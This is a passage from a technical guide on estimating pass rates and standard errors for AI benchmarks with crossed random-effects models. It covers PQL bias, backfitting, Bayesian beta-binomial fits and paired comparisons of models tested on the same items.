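The last two sums in step 4 are the penalty. They make large effects costly, especially when the variance is small, and so pull every effect toward zero. Without them, an item that passed in every run would have an infinite effect, because only an infinite logit gives a probability of exactly 1. At the solution, each item satisfies

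(its number of passes) − (the sum of its fitted probabilities) = a_i/σ²_A.

An item that always passes therefore keeps a fitted probability below 1, and the shortfall balances the penalty.

The variance update has to correct for this shrinkage, since shrunken effects vary less than the true ones. In a model with only item effects, the fit multiplies item i's raw deviation by the shrinkage factor W_i/(W_i + 1/σ²_A), where W_i is the sum of the item's weights. Schall's update divides Σ a_i² by the sum of these factors rather than by the number of items. With crossed effects, the corresponding divisor comes from the inverse of a matrix with a row for each item and each run.

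Schall's algorithm also estimates an overdispersion factor, which multiplies the variance of each outcome. A single pass or fail can't vary more than its probability implies, so the factor should be 1 here. Ghosh and colleagues keep it in the model because a value far from 1 may signal a poor fit.

### One iteration on four items

Suppose four items have three runs each and pass 3, 3, 2 and 0 times. To keep the arithmetic short, the model has item effects but no run effects, and the overdispersion factor is fixed at 1.

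At the start every logit is zero, so every fitted probability is 0.5 and every weight is 0.25. The working response is (1 − 0.5)/0.25 = 2 for a pass and −2 for a failure. The four items' average working responses are 2, 2, 0.667 and −2. All items have the same weight, so β is the plain average of these numbers, 0.667.

Each item has three outcomes, each with a weight of 0.25, so W_i is 0.75 and the shrinkage factor is 0.75/(0.75 + 1), or 3/7. The first item's raw deviation is 2 − 0.667 = 1.333, and multiplying by 3/7 gives an effect of 0.571. The other items' effects are 0.571, 0 and −1.143.

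The squared effects sum to 1.959 and the shrinkage factors to 4 × 3/7 = 1.714, so the new variance is 1.959/1.714 = 1.143. A second iteration gives a β of 0.77 and a variance of 1.54. The values converge to a β of 0.87 and a variance of 2.97, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.7.

| Passes in three runs | Effect after one iteration | Effect at convergence | Fitted probability at convergence |
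|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.571 | 1.09 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.571 | 1.09 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.12 | 0.68 |
| 0 | −1.143 | −2.07 | 0.23 |

The fitted probabilities average 0.667, exactly the observed pass rate of 8 out of 12. This always happens in a PQL fit with an intercept.

With only item effects, the true likelihood is a product of one-dimensional integrals, so we can calculate it numerically. It is highest at a standard deviation of about 3.8, more than twice the PQL estimate. Four items are too few to estimate the standard deviation well, and the likelihood is nearly as high at the PQL estimate. But PQL does typically underestimate the standard deviation.

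### Converting β to a pass rate

Converting β to a probability gives the pass rate for a typical item in a typical run, where both random effects are zero. This generally differs from the population pass rate, which is an average over easy and hard items, because their effects don't cancel out on the probability scale.

Suppose β is 1 and the item standard deviation is 2, with no run effect. A typical item has a pass rate of 73%. The pass rate rises 22 points to 95% for an item one standard deviation easier (logit 3) and falls 46 points to 27% for an item one standard deviation harder (logit −1). The average over all items is about 65%.

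Zeger and colleagues published a convenient approximation in 1988:

logit(pass rate) ≈ β/√(1 + 0.346σ²),

where σ² is the sum of the item and run variances. In the example the right-hand side is 1/√2.384 = 0.648, which corresponds to 66%. For an answer as exact as one likes, Goldstein and Rasbash (1996), in *Improved approximations for multilevel models with binary responses*, recommend simulation: draw many effects from the fitted normal distribution, convert each logit to a probability and average the results.

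The naive logistic regression avoids this problem. Its intercept is the logit of the observed pass rate, so it estimates the population pass rate correctly and only its standard error is wrong. Ghosh and colleagues found in simulations that the error in the naive intercept did not shrink as the data grew, because they compared the intercept with β, which differs from the logit of the population pass rate.

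The standard error needs converting as well. The delta method multiplies the standard error of β by the rate at which the pass rate changes with β. With the approximation above, and p for the converted pass rate, this is

SE(pass rate) ≈ SE(β) × p(1−p)/√(1 + 0.346σ²).

For 200 items and ten runs with the values in the example, β has a standard error of about 0.161. Multiplying by 0.146 gives 2.4 percentage points, close to the 2.3 points from the direct formula for a complete grid. Forgetting the conversion and multiplying by 0.73 × 0.27 would give 3.2 points. The binomial formula gives 1.1 points.

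This version of the delta method treats σ as known. Simulation can include the uncertainty in σ:

- Draw a pair of values for β and σ from their estimated joint sampling distribution.
- Convert the pair to a pass rate by averaging over many simulated effects.
- Repeat several thousand times, then take the standard error and the interval from the spread of the pass rates, as in a bootstrap.

Using the same standard normal draws for every pair, scaled by σ, keeps the simulation from adding noise of its own.

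If the target is the fixed benchmark, the pass rate is the average of the fitted probabilities of its items, with fitted values in place of any missing cells. This requires no integration over items. The standard error of the pass rate should leave out the item variance, so the standard error of β, which includes it, should not be used.

### Bias when each item has few runs

Breslow (2003), in *Whither PQL?*, warns that the method he helped develop can give badly biased variance estimates, especially with binary outcomes. The parabola approximates the log of the integrand well when there are many outcomes for each random effect, but not when there are only three pass/fail results per item.

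Statisticians understand the bias best for matched pairs, where each group has only two members. SAS's *The GLIMMIX Procedure*, a software manual, summarizes Breslow and Lin's 1995 results. If each member of the pair contributes n pass/fail trials with a 50% chance of success, PQL's estimate tends to 1 − 1/(2n) times the true variance. That is half the true variance with one trial each, and 90% of it with five. These figures hold when the variance is close to zero, and according to the manual, such results don't carry over to fully crossed designs.

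Rodríguez and Goldman (1995), in *An Assessment of Estimation Procedures for Multilevel Models with Binary Responses*, tested two programs on simulated data with larger variances and the structure of a survey of health care in Guatemala. Both programs substantially underestimated the variances and the effects of covariates, and their estimates of the covariate effects were no better than those from a logistic regression that ignored the grouping. However, these programs used marginal quasi-likelihood, a cruder relative of PQL that calculates the working response from the fixed effects alone.

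Goldstein and Rasbash repeated the experiment with PQL itself. Each of their 200 simulated data sets had 2,449 outcomes in 1,558 small groups (about 1.6 per group), which were nested in 161 larger groups. They compared ordinary PQL, which they call first-order PQL, with a second-order version that adds another term to the approximation.

| Quantity | True value | First-order PQL | Second-order PQL |
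|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.665 | 0.548 | 0.660 |
| Effects of three covariates | 1 | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| Standard deviation between small groups | 1 | 0.457 | 0.802 |
| Standard deviation between larger groups | 1 | 0.800 | 0.968 |

The standard errors nearly matched how much the estimates varied between data sets, but the estimates were biased. For one covariate, the spread in the simulations implies that a 95% interval from first-order PQL would contain the true effect well under half the time.

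The estimated pass rate is affected much less, because the errors in the intercept and in the variances partly cancel. When the covariates are zero, the approximate conversion gives a pass rate of 62.5% from the true values and 61.8% from the first-order estimates. The standard error of the pass rate is a greater concern, because underestimating the item variance makes it too small. In the example with four items, PQL gives a standard error of about 0.18 for the population pass rate, exact maximum likelihood gives 0.21, and averaging by item gives 0.24. Part of the difference between the last two arises because maximum likelihood does not correct for estimating the average from the same four items. PQL still does better than the binomial formula, which gives 0.14.

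The closest match to a benchmark is Bellio and Varin's simulation in *A comparison of scalable estimation methods for large-scale logistic regression models*, which used a logistic model with two crossed sets of effects and up to a million outcomes. In their largest data sets, each row had only four or five outcomes, while each column had hundreds or more. A benchmark with five runs has the same imbalance, with items as rows and runs as columns. PQL's estimate of the row standard deviation had a very large bias, but its estimate of the column standard deviation was more accurate. The bias goes away only as the number of outcomes per row grows, so removing it from a benchmark's item variance takes more runs, not just more items.

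The number of runs needed depends on the item variance. Goldstein and Rasbash expect first-order PQL to perform well when variances are no larger than about 0.5, and they cite a study in which the second-order version had biases of at most 4% with 24 to 96 outcomes per group and variances up to 1. Benchmark items vary far more than this. At a pass rate of about 65%, if items account for half of the total variance, as in Wang's rule of thumb, the item variance is about 8 on the log-odds scale. If they account for two-thirds, as is typical of Wang's software-engineering benchmarks, it is about 21. First-order PQL with a handful of runs therefore estimates item variance poorly on most benchmarks.

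### Items that always pass or always fail

Ghosh and colleagues say that Schall's estimate is thought to be close to the maximum likelihood estimate except when some pass probabilities are very near zero or one. Many pass probabilities on benchmarks are that extreme. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, models either passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

Such items carry little information about how extreme their effects are. An item with a logit of 3 has a 78% chance of passing five times out of five, and one with a logit of 6 has a 99% chance. After five passes, logits of 3, 6 and 10 are all plausible. The estimated item variance then depends heavily on the assumption that the effects are normally distributed, because the few items with mixed results determine the width of the whole distribution.

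The item effects may not follow a normal curve. Some tasks are impossible because their tests are defective, and some have answers that the model has memorized. These items form clumps at the ends of the scale that no single normal curve can describe. According to Ghosh and colleagues, most statisticians consider these models robust to mild departures from normality, though such departures are hard to detect. The mean-square formulas don't require a particular distribution, so they provide a useful check. If the converted standard error from a mixed model is far below the one from averaging by item, the analyst should suspect the mixed model's fit.

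A more serious error arises when the spread of difficulty depends on a covariate. Heagerty and Kurland (2001), in *Misspecified maximum likelihood estimates and generalised linear mixed models*, found that a simple model with one variance for all groups can then give substantially biased regression coefficients. Suppose typical geometry and algebra items both have a logit of 1, but the standard deviation of item logits is 1 in geometry and 3 in algebra. The average pass rates are then about 70% in geometry and 62% in algebra. A model with a single standard deviation would attribute much of this gap to a nonexistent difference between typical items. Giving each topic its own item variance solves the problem if there are enough items in each.

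### More accurate fits

The glmer function in lme4, a free R package, is a common way to fit these models. Ly, Christensen and colleagues describe its three levels of accuracy, which the user chooses with the nAGQ setting, in *Fitting generalized linear mixed-effects models using lme4*.

With nAGQ=0, glmer finds β and the effects together in one penalized fit, much as PQL does, but estimates the variances from the Laplace approximation to the likelihood. This is fast but rough. The default, nAGQ=1, optimizes β separately and lets the width of the peak change with β. In simulations by Ghosh and colleagues, their PQL algorithm fell between these two settings in accuracy. Those simulations had smaller variances and many more outcomes per effect than a typical benchmark.

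Setting nAGQ above 1 selects adaptive Gauss–Hermite quadrature, which evaluates each integrand at several points around its peak and takes a weighted sum. Ly and colleagues use the example of a toenail infection trial with an average of 6.5 yes-or-no outcomes per patient, for which the Laplace approximation is unreliable and quadrature is necessary. A benchmark with six or seven runs per item provides about as little information on each item's effect.

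However, glmer offers quadrature only for models with a single set of simple random effects, so it can't fit crossed items and runs this way. This limit rarely matters when runs differ only by sampling seed, because the runs have no effect of their own and the model needs only item effects. Analysts should then use quadrature and increase the number of points until the estimates stop changing. With a few training seeds, they can enter the runs as fixed effects and still use quadrature for the items, if their claim covers only the copies they tested. A claim about the training method needs a random run effect, so it requires a different fitting method.

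One alternative is the composite likelihood of Bellio and colleagues, which replaces the large integral with many one-dimensional ones. It uses a probit model, in which a pass occurs when β + a_i + b_j plus a standard normal error is above zero. Sums of normal variables are normal, so averaging over the effects leaves another probit model with the intercept

γ = β/√(1 + σ²_A + σ²_B).

This relation is exact, whereas the logistic version is only approximate. The method has three fits:

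- A fit to all the outcomes, ignoring both sets of effects, estimates γ.
- A fit with item effects only, holding γ fixed, estimates σ²_A/(1 + σ²_B).
- A fit with run effects only, again holding γ fixed, estimates σ²_B/(1 + σ²_A).

Solving the three equations gives β and both variances. Each fit misspecifies the dependence between outcomes but still estimates its own quantity consistently. With no covariates, the first fit reproduces the observed pass rate exactly, so an analyst who wants only the pass rate can stop there and calculate the standard error by two-way clustering.

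Bellio and colleagues also tested how many quadrature points the one-dimensional integrals require. A single point, which is the Laplace approximation, substantially underestimated the standard deviations of the random effects, even in large data sets. Five points removed the bias, and 25 gave practically the same results as five. The true standard deviations in these tests were at most 1, so a benchmark with a much larger item variance may need more points.

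Bellio and Varin adapted the method to logistic models with an approximate conversion like the one above, using 0.304 in place of 0.346. Their version usually estimated both the coefficients and the variances more accurately than PQL. When the true variances were much larger, the approximate conversion made the estimates less accurate, and PQL estimated the coefficients better in data sets of more than 100,000 outcomes. The original probit version doesn't have this weakness, but its theory requires each run's share of the data to approach zero. With three training seeds, each run holds a third of the data, and no fitting method can make up for having so few runs.

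Ly and colleagues describe the usual confidence interval of ±1.96 standard errors as the fastest and least accurate of glmer's three options. Profile intervals, which follow the shape of the likelihood, are more accurate. The parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model and refits it each time, is slower but more accurate still. It can also give an interval for any quantity calculated from the fit, including the converted pass rate. But it can't correct a variance that the original fit underestimated, because it simulates from that same variance.

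### Bayesian fits and the beta-binomial model

Bayesian methods avoid the Laplace approximation by sampling all the parameters and effects from their posterior distribution, given the data and a prior. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is the standard way to do this. Each draw of β and the variances converts to a pass rate, so the draws directly provide an interval that includes the uncertainty in the variances.

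Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for analyzing evaluations in this way. They recommend it particularly for agent benchmarks, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars and researchers can afford few repetitions. One of their examples covers four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants. Each model attempted each task ten times at each setting, for 11,650 outcomes in total. On most tasks the models either always passed or always failed.

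They report that ordinary standard errors are much narrower than the intervals from their models, and call the standard errors overconfident. Their first example doesn't support this. It has one answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to each of 1,257 coding questions. Their model gives a 95% interval of 44% to 49%, and the binomial formula gives 44% to 50%. For 6,768 reasoning questions, both methods give 83% to 85%. The standard errors look narrower because one standard error either side of an estimate covers only about half the width of a 95% interval. With one answer per question, the outcomes are independent, so the ordinary standard errors didn't understate the uncertainty.

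The GAIA example has repeated attempts, and Luettgau and colleagues compared two versions of the statistical model on it. Both have a difficulty term for each task, shared across all the AI models. In the binomial version, ability, difficulty and reasoning effort fully determine the chance of a pass. The beta-binomial version draws that chance from a Beta distribution around the value those factors predict, separately for each combination of AI model, task and reasoning effort. A concentration parameter κ sets the spread of the distribution. Beyond what the prediction explains, two attempts in the same combination have a correlation of 1/(κ + 1). Wang's rule for items corresponds to κ = 1, or a correlation of one-half. The beta-binomial version predicted the results better.

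Luettgau and colleagues attribute this to binomial models struggling when most tasks have pass rates of 0 or 1. That is true only if the item variance is small, because a normal distribution of logits with a standard deviation of 3 or 4 also puts most pass probabilities near 0 or 1. Their prior for the standard deviation of task difficulty puts 95% of its weight below 1, which is far less than benchmark items usually show. Thousands of outcomes can outweigh such a prior, but in a small evaluation it would pull the estimated item variance down and make the interval too narrow. An analyst with few items should choose a wider prior and check how much the interval changes.

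Buran and Čadek make the same extension to a Rasch model, in which the logit of a pass is the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. The extension hardly changed the ranking of agents, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. Two agents can therefore keep their ranks while the evidence that they differ becomes much weaker.

*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known security flaws in software, found a similar improvement. The beta-binomial version scored 155 units higher than the binomial one, with a standard error of 21, on an estimate of how well each model predicts outcomes left out of the data. Letting flaws differ in how sharply they distinguish strong systems from weak ones did not improve the fit further.

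The extra variation in these studies is relative to the chance of success that the model predicts from overall ability and difficulty. An agent may be unusually good at one task, so that every attempt at it has a higher chance of success than predicted. This doesn't require the attempts to influence one another. If they are independent and the agent's chance of solving the task is fixed, the number of successes is exactly binomial. These task-specific strengths belong in the standard error for the item population but not in the one for a fixed benchmark.

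## Use backfitting when the data are large and sparse

Programs such as lme4 solve for all the item and run effects together, and the time this takes grows much faster than the data. Backfitting solves for one set of effects at a time, so its running time can grow in proportion to the number of outcomes. Ghosh and colleagues developed their version for online shops, where hundreds of thousands of customers each rate a few products. Few AI evaluations are nearly that large, but an archive of results from many models can be.

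### The cost of solving for every effect

Each weighted least-squares fit in a mixed model requires solving a system of linear equations, with one equation for each effect. With R row effects and C column effects, standard software takes about (R+C)³ steps. The N outcomes must fit into the RC cells of the row-by-column table, so the larger of R and C is at least √N, and the number of steps grows at least as fast as N^1.5. Even at that minimum rate, ten times as many outcomes take about 32 times as long. In *Backfitting for large scale crossed random effects regressions*, Ghosh, Hastie and Owen (2021) timed single iterations of lmer, the lme4 function for linear mixed models. The time grew roughly as N^1.5 in one simulation and as N^2.1 in a sparser one.

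Crossed effects make the computation difficult. If a model has only item effects, each outcome involves one effect, so the equations can be solved separately for each item and computing time is proportional to the number of outcomes, N. Adding run effects makes the equations depend on which runs covered which items, and when the table has haphazard gaps, they don't simplify.

Software can reduce the computing time by eliminating the item effects first. No item's effect appears in another item's equation, so the software can write each item effect in terms of the run effects and substitute, which leaves one equation per run. Computing time then depends mostly on the cube of the number of runs or the number of items, whichever is smaller. A benchmark with ten runs is therefore easy to fit however many items it has, and computing time becomes a serious obstacle only when both numbers are large.

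### Shrunken means, taken in turn

For a linear model with only an intercept β, backfitting alternates between two updates:

a_i = [sum over item i's outcomes of (Y_ij − β − b_j)] / (n_i + λ_A),

b_j = [sum over run j's outcomes of (Y_ij − β − a_i)] / (m_j + λ_B).

Here item i has n_i outcomes, run j has m_j outcomes, λ_A is σ²_E/σ²_A and λ_B is σ²_E/σ²_B. Each effect is the mean of the residuals after subtracting the other terms, shrunk toward zero because the divisor is larger than the number of outcomes. Each update takes one pass through the data, and one sweep consists of both updates.

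In the small grid of five items and four runs, the variances estimated from mean squares give λ_A = 0.5 and λ_B = 11. The item update multiplies each raw deviation by 4/4.5, or 0.89, and the run update multiplies by 5/16, or 0.31. Item A's effect is 0.36 and run 2's is 0.06. Every run covers every item and the item effects sum to zero, so subtracting them leaves each run's average unchanged. A second sweep would change nothing, and the same is true of any complete grid with equally weighted outcomes if the algorithm centers the effects to sum to zero.

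Missing outcomes make further sweeps necessary. Suppose run 3 crashed on items A and B, which every other run passed. Its three remaining outcomes are all failures, and the plain average of the 18 recorded outcomes falls from 0.60 to 0.556. The first item update shows that C, D and E are harder than average as a group, so run 3's adjusted score is 0.23 instead of 0. The estimate of β is 0.594 after the first item update, 0.586 after the first run update and 0.584 from the second sweep onward, which reverses more than half of the drop in the plain average.

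The number of sweeps needed depends on how much of the error remains after each one. For a large set of clothing ratings, Ghosh and colleagues calculated that about 64% of the error remains after a sweep without centering and 33% after a sweep with it. At these rates, reducing the error by a factor of 10,000 takes about 21 sweeps without centering and eight with it, and their centered algorithm did take eight.

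Their proof that the number of sweeps stays bounded as the data grow requires every cell to have nearly the same chance of being observed, within a factor of about 1.27. In practice, the method also converged quickly on much more uneven data. It is slow when the table splits into separate blocks, for example if coding models have results only on coding items and medical models only on medical items. No outcome then connects the two blocks, so you can't tell from the data whether one group of models is stronger or its items are easier.

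### The logistic version

For passes and fails, Ghosh and colleagues put backfitting inside penalized quasi-likelihood (PQL), with its working responses z_ij and weights w_ij. Their algorithm has six steps:

1. Calculate the working responses and weights from the current fitted probabilities.
2. Subtract the column effects from the working responses, then fit the row effects and β together.
3. Subtract the new row effects instead, then fit the column effects and β together.
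4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fitted logits stop changing.
5. Update the two variances and return to step 1, unless the new weights have made a negligible difference.
6. Calculate the standard errors of β.

The row effects are now weighted shrunken means. If W_i is the sum of row i's weights, then

a_i = [sum over row i of w_ij(z_ij − β − b_j)] / (W_i + 1/σ²_A).

Weights differ from cell to cell, so even a complete grid usually needs more than one sweep.

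Ghosh and colleagues call the joint updates in steps 2 and 3 "clubbing". Without them, backfitting converges slowly, because adding a constant to β and subtracting it from every a_i leaves the fitted values unchanged. In a linear model of the small grid with item effects only, alternating between β and the item effects would remove only 11% of the error in β per sweep. Reducing that error by a factor of 10,000 would take 78 sweeps, and more with more runs per item. The joint update solves for both at once by setting β to a weighted average of the item means, with weights proportional to 1/(σ²_A + σ²_E/n_i), and then shrinking each item toward that average.

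Covariates that describe items cause the same problem. If the model has a coefficient for geometry, a constant can move between that coefficient and the effects of all the geometry items. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the effects within such a category sum to zero at the solution. Clubbing enforces this constraint at every update, and it helped much more in logistic models than in linear ones.

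With crossed effects, the exact divisor in the variance update requires the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of part of an inverse matrix with R+C rows. Calculating this trace would bring back the computation that backfitting avoids. Ghosh and colleagues approximate it by leaving out the blocks of the matrix that link rows to columns. The remaining matrix is diagonal, so the divisor becomes the sum of the shrinkage factors W_i/(W_i + 1/σ²_A), as in a model with row effects alone.

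They prove that the error from this shortcut becomes negligible, relative to the number of rows, as sparse data grow. The proof doesn't cover data with only a handful of runs. With three training seeds and many items, the shortcut divides by the sum of the shrinkage factors, which is almost 3, whereas an unbiased estimate would divide by 2. The estimated run variance is therefore about a third too small.

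**The standard errors.** Once the weights have settled, each coefficient is a weighted sum of the working responses. Write h_ij for the weight of one outcome in that sum, h_i for the total weight of row i and h_j for the total weight of column j. The variance of the coefficient is then

σ²_A × [sum of h_i²] + σ²_B × [sum of h_j²] + [sum of h_ij²/w_ij].

The formula uses only row totals, column totals and one pass through the outcomes, so computing it also takes time proportional to N. On a complete grid with equal weights, the first two terms are the usual σ²_A/I and σ²_B/J.

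Both the preprint and the journal version of the logistic paper print 1/σ²_A and 1/σ²_B in the covariance of the working response. This must be a misprint, because two outcomes that share a row have a covariance of σ²_A, and a larger row variance should make the estimate less certain. The variances appear without inverses in the linear paper and in *Scalable Krylov Subspace Methods for Generalized Mixed-Effects Models with Crossed Random Effects* (Kündig and Sigrist, 2025). On a benchmark with an item variance of 8 in log-odds, the printed formula would make the item term 64 times too small.

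### Timings and the Stitch Fix ratings

Ghosh and colleagues compared their backfitting algorithm with glmer on simulated data with equal numbers of rows and columns. On the largest data sets, glmer's running time grew approximately as N^1.68, so ten times the data took about 48 times as long. Glmer's faster, rougher setting reduced its running time only by a constant factor. Backfitting's time grew roughly in proportion to N, and the number of iterations fell slightly, from 10–12 on small data sets to 8 or 9 on large ones.

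The paper's main example comes from Stitch Fix, a company that sends clothes to its clients. The data contain 5,000,000 ratings by 744,482 clients of 3,547 garments, about 0.2% of all possible pairs. The outcome is whether the client gave the garment the top rating for fit. The model has 34 coefficients, for features such as the client's size and the garment's main material. Backfitting converged in 14 iterations, with estimated variances of 0.68 between clients and 0.21 between garments.

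Naive logistic regression, which omits random effects, underestimated the variance of every coefficient, by factors from 2.72 to 1,467. The largest factor was for the fabric modal, whose standard error rose from 0.007 to 0.262, and the second largest was for rayon. The naive estimates were also less efficient. For one coefficient, the true variance of the naive estimate was 11 times that of the mixed-model estimate.

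These results evidently come from the correct covariance formula, because the paper reports a standard error of 0.020 for rayon in the mixed model. With the misprinted formula, a garment variance of 0.21 would enter as 4.8, and no fabric coefficient could have a standard error below 0.07.

Bellio and colleagues analyzed almost the same ratings with a probit model and 12 coefficients. They computed standard errors with both two-way clustering and the pigeonhole bootstrap, and the two sets of standard errors agreed closely.

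| Analysis of Stitch Fix data | Outcome | Naive variance too small by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues, linear model | Rating on a ten-point scale | 1.75 to 345 |
| Ghosh and colleagues, logistic model | Top rating for fit or not | 2.72 to 1,467 |
| Bellio and colleagues, probit model | Top rating for fit or not | 3 to 954 |

The agreement is good evidence that the large factors are real, because the probit standard errors don't depend on normally distributed effects. The correction also changes the conclusions. In the naive probit model, loose or oversized garments got more top ratings, with an estimate 36 standard errors above zero. With the corrected standard error, that figure fell to 1.8.

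### Why a pass rate has no thousandfold error

The extreme factors are for garment traits, such as fabric. A fabric coefficient compares one group of garments with another, so its precision depends on the number of garments, but the naive regression treats every rating as independent. The average garment has about 1,400 ratings, and the most popular has about 138,000. The factors for client traits are much smaller because a typical client gave only about seven ratings.

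The intercept is the closest counterpart of a pass rate. Its standard error rose from 0.022 to 0.048, which increased the variance by a factor of 4.8. Even this factor does not carry over to benchmarks, because the intercept describes a hypothetical client whose chest and dress sizes are both zero. Extrapolating that far from real clients makes even the naive error large.

If there is no run effect, the design effect for a benchmark's pass rate is at most the number of runs, so with ten runs the correct standard error is at most 3.2 times the naive one.

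The fabric result has a counterpart in AI evaluation. Suppose an analyst pools the answers of 1,000 models to the same items and asks whether models do worse on geometry than on algebra. Each item's difficulty affects 1,000 outcomes. If the benchmark has only 40 geometry items, adding models can't make up for that, and the naive variance could be hundreds of times too small.

### When an evaluator needs it

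A benchmark of 500 items with ten runs has 510 random effects. Solving for them directly takes about 130 million steps, which takes an ordinary computer well under a second. Backfitting has no advantage at this size, and it has the same bias as PQL when items nearly always pass or fail.

Missing outcomes alone are not a reason for backfitting either. For their linear model, Ghosh and colleagues estimate the variances with a method by Gao and Owen that needs only sums of squares, even in an incomplete table. With I items and J runs, the expected values are

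- for the sum of squares within items, (σ²_B + σ²_E)(N − I)
- for the sum of squares within runs, (σ²_A + σ²_E)(N − J)
- for the total sum of squares, σ²_A(N − Σn_i²/N) + σ²_B(N − Σm_j²/N) + σ²_E(N − 1).

Setting the observed sums equal to these values gives three equations for the three variances. The variance of the plain pass rate is then

σ²_A × Σn_i²/N² + σ²_B × Σm_j²/N² + σ²_E/N.

This extends the direct formula for a complete grid to one with gaps, but it doesn't correct the pass rate itself if the gaps fall mainly on hard items.

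Backfitting is mainly useful for large archives of responses, with models in place of runs as the second random effect. Suppose an archive covers 100,000 items and 20,000 models, counting versions and fine-tuned copies separately, and has results for 1% of the combinations. Even after eliminating the item effects, a direct solution takes about 8 trillion steps, and a logistic fit repeats that solution many times. A backfitting sweep only passes through the 20 million outcomes. The analyst might use the fit to estimate how pass rates depend on an item's topic or a model's size, or to find unusually hard items.

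A faster algorithm can't fix the problem of missing scores in such archives. Developers choose which benchmarks to run and which results to publish, so whether a score is missing probably depends on what it would have been.

### Newer methods for large data

Kündig and Sigrist solve the full system with the conjugate gradient method, which improves an approximate solution step by step. Each step multiplies the matrix by a vector, which takes little computation because most of the matrix's entries are zero. To speed up convergence, they use a preconditioner, a rough substitute for the matrix that is easy to invert. One of their preconditioners amounts to a forward backfitting sweep followed by a backward one. They use random vectors to estimate the logarithm of a determinant, the other part of the likelihood that takes a lot of computation.

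Kündig and Sigrist report speedups of up to about 30,000 times over standard matrix methods, with essentially the same estimates. They fitted a model with two crossed effects to MovieLens 32M, a large set of movie ratings, in less than four minutes. lme4 took more than 38 hours to fit the same model, and several other programs ran out of memory. For an evaluator, the main advantage of their method over backfitting is that it computes the same Laplace approximation as glmer does by default, without PQL's additional approximations. The Laplace approximation can still be poor when each item has only a few outcomes.

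The composite likelihood of Bellio and colleagues avoids that problem by integrating over one effect at a time. In their simulations, its computing time was also proportional to N. They extrapolate that it would take about 45 minutes for 100 million outcomes, compared with more than 12.9 days for the Laplace approximation in a program that is faster than glmer.

Takeishi and Sugasawa (2025), in *Scalable Estimation of Crossed Random Effects Models via Multi-way Discretization*, instead allow each set of effects only a limited number of distinct values, by default about the square root of the number of rows or columns. The algorithm alternates between assigning each row and column to a value and re-estimating the values, which avoids integrating over the effects. It doesn't assume that the effects are normally distributed, and it extends to graded scores, counts and more than two crossed factors.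 It could therefore suit an archive in which models, items and graders all have effects.

They also tested the alternatives on simulated yes-or-no data with up to 80,000 outcomes. Backfitting and glmer's fast setting took the least time, but at the largest size their mean squared errors were at least 40% higher than those of the Laplace fits. The 95% intervals from the fast setting contained the true coefficients only about 89% of the time, compared with 93% to 94% for the new method.

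However, the simplest standard errors that Takeishi and Sugasawa propose treat the estimated effects as known. This works for covariates that vary from one outcome to the next, as all of them did in these simulations. But the standard error would be much too small for the coefficient of an item's topic, or for a pass rate on the item population, because it would leave out the item variance.

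## Compare models tested on the same items

People often use benchmark scores to judge which of two models is better. If both models answered the same items, item difficulty adds less uncertainty to the gap between their scores than to either score alone, because a hard item lowers both. An item affects the gap only if it suits one model better than the other.

### What cancels and what remains

For model m, item i and run j, the additive model becomes

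Y_mij = μ_m + a_i + c_mi + b_mj + e_mij.

Here a_i is the part of the item's shift that both models share, and c_mi is the part specific to model m. The variance of c_mi is the model-by-item variance, σ²_C. Each model has its own run effects b_mj because a run belongs to only one model. When we subtract one pass rate from the other, every a_i appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it drops out. The model-specific shifts are different numbers and remain. With I items and J runs of each model,

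Var(difference) = 2 × [σ²_C/I + σ²_B/J + σ²_E/(IJ)].

Miller derives the same result from the covariance. When both models answer the same questions, the variance of the difference between their scores is smaller than it would be with unrelated sets of questions. The reduction is twice the covariance between the two models' pass probabilities, divided by the number of questions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that item difficulty cancels only if both models face the same items with the same weights. If one model's runs crashed before the hard items, the difference between the two scores also reflects the difference in item difficulty.

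Model-specific shifts can be large even when total scores are nearly equal. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyzed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*. Two 70-billion-parameter models differed by seven correct answers in total, but one was better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction about three objects.

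Another pair differed by four answers on 250 questions about humorous edits to names. One of these models did about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C. Luo and colleagues picked these pairs as illustrations, so they are not typical, but they show that some model-by-item variance comes from a tendency to choose certain letters and has little to do with skill. This variance still belongs in the standard error, because the gap between the models would change on a new set of items where A was correct more often and C less often.

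### Two models with ten runs each

In the example with 200 items and ten runs, the item variance was 0.15. Suppose a second model has the same variances, and that 0.11 of the item variance is shared and 0.04 is specific to each model. The run variance is 0.0004 and the residual variance 0.0896, as before. The correct variance of the difference is

2 × [0.04/200 + 0.0004/10 + 0.0896/2,000] = 0.00057,

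so the standard error is 2.39 percentage points. The binomial formula, applied to each model's 2,000 outcomes, gives √(2 × 0.24/2,000), or 1.55 points. At the usual 5% level, a test based on the binomial figure would find a significant difference between two equally good models about one time in five.

If an analyst calculates the correct standard error of each score, 2.89 points, but combines them as if the models had taken different tests, the result is a standard error of 4.09 points for the gap. Readers do the same informally when they check whether two error bars overlap. If the models score 60% and 66%, their 95% intervals run from 54.3% to 65.7% and from 60.3% to 71.7%. These intervals overlap, but the paired interval for the gap is 1.3 to 10.7 points, which excludes zero.

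The table gives the standard error of the difference in percentage points.

| Runs per model | SD of run effect | Naive | Items allowed for, but unpaired | Paired, item population | Paired, fixed benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.55 | 4.09 | 2.39 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.55 | 3.99 | 2.21 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 | 3.61 | 3.00 |

With one run of each model, the naive standard error is too large for the item population, because it includes the shared difficulty and there are no repeated answers to count twice. With ten runs it is too small. The paired variance divided by the naive one is

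1 − ρ_S + (J−1)ρ_C + (I−1)ρ_B,

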